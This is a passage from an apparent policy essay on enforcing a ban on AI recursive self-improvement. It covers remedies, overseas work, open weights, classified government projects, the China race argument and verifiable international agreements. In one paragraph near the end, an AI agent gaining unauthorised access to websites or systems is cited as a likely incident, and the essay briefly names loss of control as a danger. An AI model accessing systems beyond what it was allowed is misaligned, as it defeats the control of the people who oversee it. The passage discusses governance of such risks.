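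Methods are harder to recall. If Ana's agent was too new to use lawfully when it proposed the training schedule, she would still know the schedule's three numbers after the agent was deleted. Destroying a $500 million successor over a 4% saving would also be disproportionate, and a court might refuse to order it. For a breach of a waiting period, an order to wait longer would be more practical. If the developer started using a model 60 days too early, the agency could add 180 days to the successor's own wait. This would more than cancel the time gained, and the agency would not have to trace which ideas came from the unlawful work.

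### Work beyond the border

A developer could try to avoid the ban by moving the work abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Congress would therefore have to indicate that the ban covers American companies and citizens wherever they work. Courts could then punish executives who stayed in the United States or returned to it. Investigators would still need the other government's help to collect evidence. The Kill Switch Act allows investigations outside the United States only where they are "consistent with applicable law".

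Moving a whole frontier developer abroad would be difficult because it would need a large data centre, a supply of chips and a willing host, and the Commerce Department could use export controls to stop it from sending its weights or buying more American chips. A research team could move more easily. A dozen people with a few servers in another country could let AI agents design experiments there and email the results home. The law should therefore require the same records for a foreign subsidiary's method as for one from the company's own laboratory before a large training run uses it.

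Congress could also cover foreign developers that want American customers by letting them sell a model only if they supplied its development records, much as the EU applies its AI Act to American companies that sell there. A company that refused would lose the American market without the agency having to prove that it broke the ban. This would give the United States little influence over a developer that has enough customers elsewhere or works for a foreign military.

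Models with public weights are the hardest to control. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it after the publisher withdraws it, and the publisher may not know who they are. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A ban could stop American developers from publishing weights, but not foreign developers.

That figure also affects how long a waiting period can usefully be. Under a 90-day wait, American developers would do their research with models at least three months old, which might be only about a month ahead of what anyone could download. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month wait, a foreign group could do its research with open models about five months more advanced than those an American developer could lawfully use. The comparison is rough because the wait starts when training ends, while outsiders usually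 date a model from its release. Still, it suggests that a long wait needs either international agreement or restrictions on publishing weights.

### The government's own projects

A ban that applies only to companies could leave the government free to do the same work in secret. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only those who sell access to a model, so it would not normally apply to a military laboratory. If Congress wanted to include classified projects, it would have to say so and give inspectors security clearances. Otherwise a developer could move its most advanced research into a defence contract, where the agency's auditors could not inspect it.

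The executive branch would also be policing its own secret projects. Congress could require independent inspectors general to examine these projects and report to its intelligence committees, and let staff report breaches to them without revealing secrets to the public. Scher suggests that leaders should publicly declare secret frontier research a serious offence even when a superior orders it. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration is easy to make, but its effect depends on whether leaders mean it.

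An exemption for classified work would weaken the case for a treaty. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept limits on their own laboratories if the Pentagon could continue its research, and American officials would likewise suspect a secret Chinese project.

### The argument about China

Opponents of a ban argue that it would let China take the lead. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* quotes Mike Johnson as saying that if the United States imposes regulations, "China will overlap us". Amodei has the same worry about authoritarian states in general. The worry is more serious with recursive self-improvement than in an ordinary technological race, because the first country to automate its research might keep getting further ahead. A leading country that delayed even briefly could then lose its lead for good.

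How long an American lead would last under a ban depends on how much the ban slowed each side. If *L* is the lead in months, and *u* and *c* are the American and Chinese speeds under the ban as shares of the speed before it, the lead lasts *L*/(*c* − *u*) months.

| Effect of the ban | A 4-month lead lasts | An 8-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The US slows to half speed and China does not slow | 8 months | 16 months |
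| The US slows to half speed and export controls slow China to three quarters | 16 months | 32 months |
| Both slow to half speed | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

These speeds are only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that both countries were progressing equally fast before the ban, but it shows why the size of the lead matters. A country that is eight months ahead can spend some of that time on safety and still be ahead afterwards. Anthropic has done this on a small scale, delaying the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei that Common Dreams reproduced. A delay of several years would require a much larger lead than the United States appears to have.

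Export controls could lengthen the time available, because China needs large numbers of advanced chips for frontier training. Amodei, Khanna and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill support some form of export controls. The controls would do less to prevent small experiments, which need few chips, and they create friction in negotiations. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

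China's progress also depends partly on America's. The same article reports that the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. If that is accurate, slower American progress would give China less to copy and might slow its progress too. But stolen weights could wipe out an American lead overnight, so better security is necessary with or without a ban.

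How much a ban would set back the United States also depends on what it forbids. A ban on full RSI would have almost no effect until full RSI became possible. At that point, the fear of falling behind would be greatest and the pressure to repeal the law strongest. If the main danger is that people lose control of such systems, an American ban would not protect Americans from a Chinese system. Both sides of the debate therefore have a reason to want China bound by the same rule.

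### An agreement that both sides could check

Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would halt progress towards superintelligence by controlling AI chips and restricting research. The draft restricts research because better methods and data would continue to advance the technology if governments controlled only chips. It distinguishes research that governments would monitor from research they would ban. Rivals would not trust each other to enforce the rules at home, so a technical body with staff from certain member countries could verify compliance.

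Under the draft, each member "prohibits and prevents" the banned research and sets most of the penalties itself. A member could therefore pass a strict law and enforce it weakly. Scher's later study suggests that international bodies should oversee searches, to avoid both lenient self-policing and abuse by foreign inspectors. It also cites arms control treaties from SALT I to New START, which let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means and forbade interference with them. Satellites can locate a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are doing.

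Rivals would find it nearly impossible to verify an agreement about who designed a model, because each side would have to show the other its agents' transcripts, which would reveal its best methods. Verifying a limit on the size of training runs or a waiting period would reveal less. For example, each country could lodge the fingerprints of its finished weights with a neutral body and let inspectors check a sample of research jobs on the developer's premises. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared data centres.

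Official talks have not reached this stage. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The White House uses its term for AI in general, so the wording does not mean that the talks concern a ban on superintelligence.

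The next exchange was due in November. On 11 November the Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They were also setting up the direct channel. He did not mention limits on development, inspections or penalties.

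The incident channel would probably not cover RSI either. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. A model could design its successor without gaining such access. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for passing the reports on, and probably technical staff to do it. An American inspectorate could supply much of this, and the channel could later carry notices of large training runs. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the current relationship could support.
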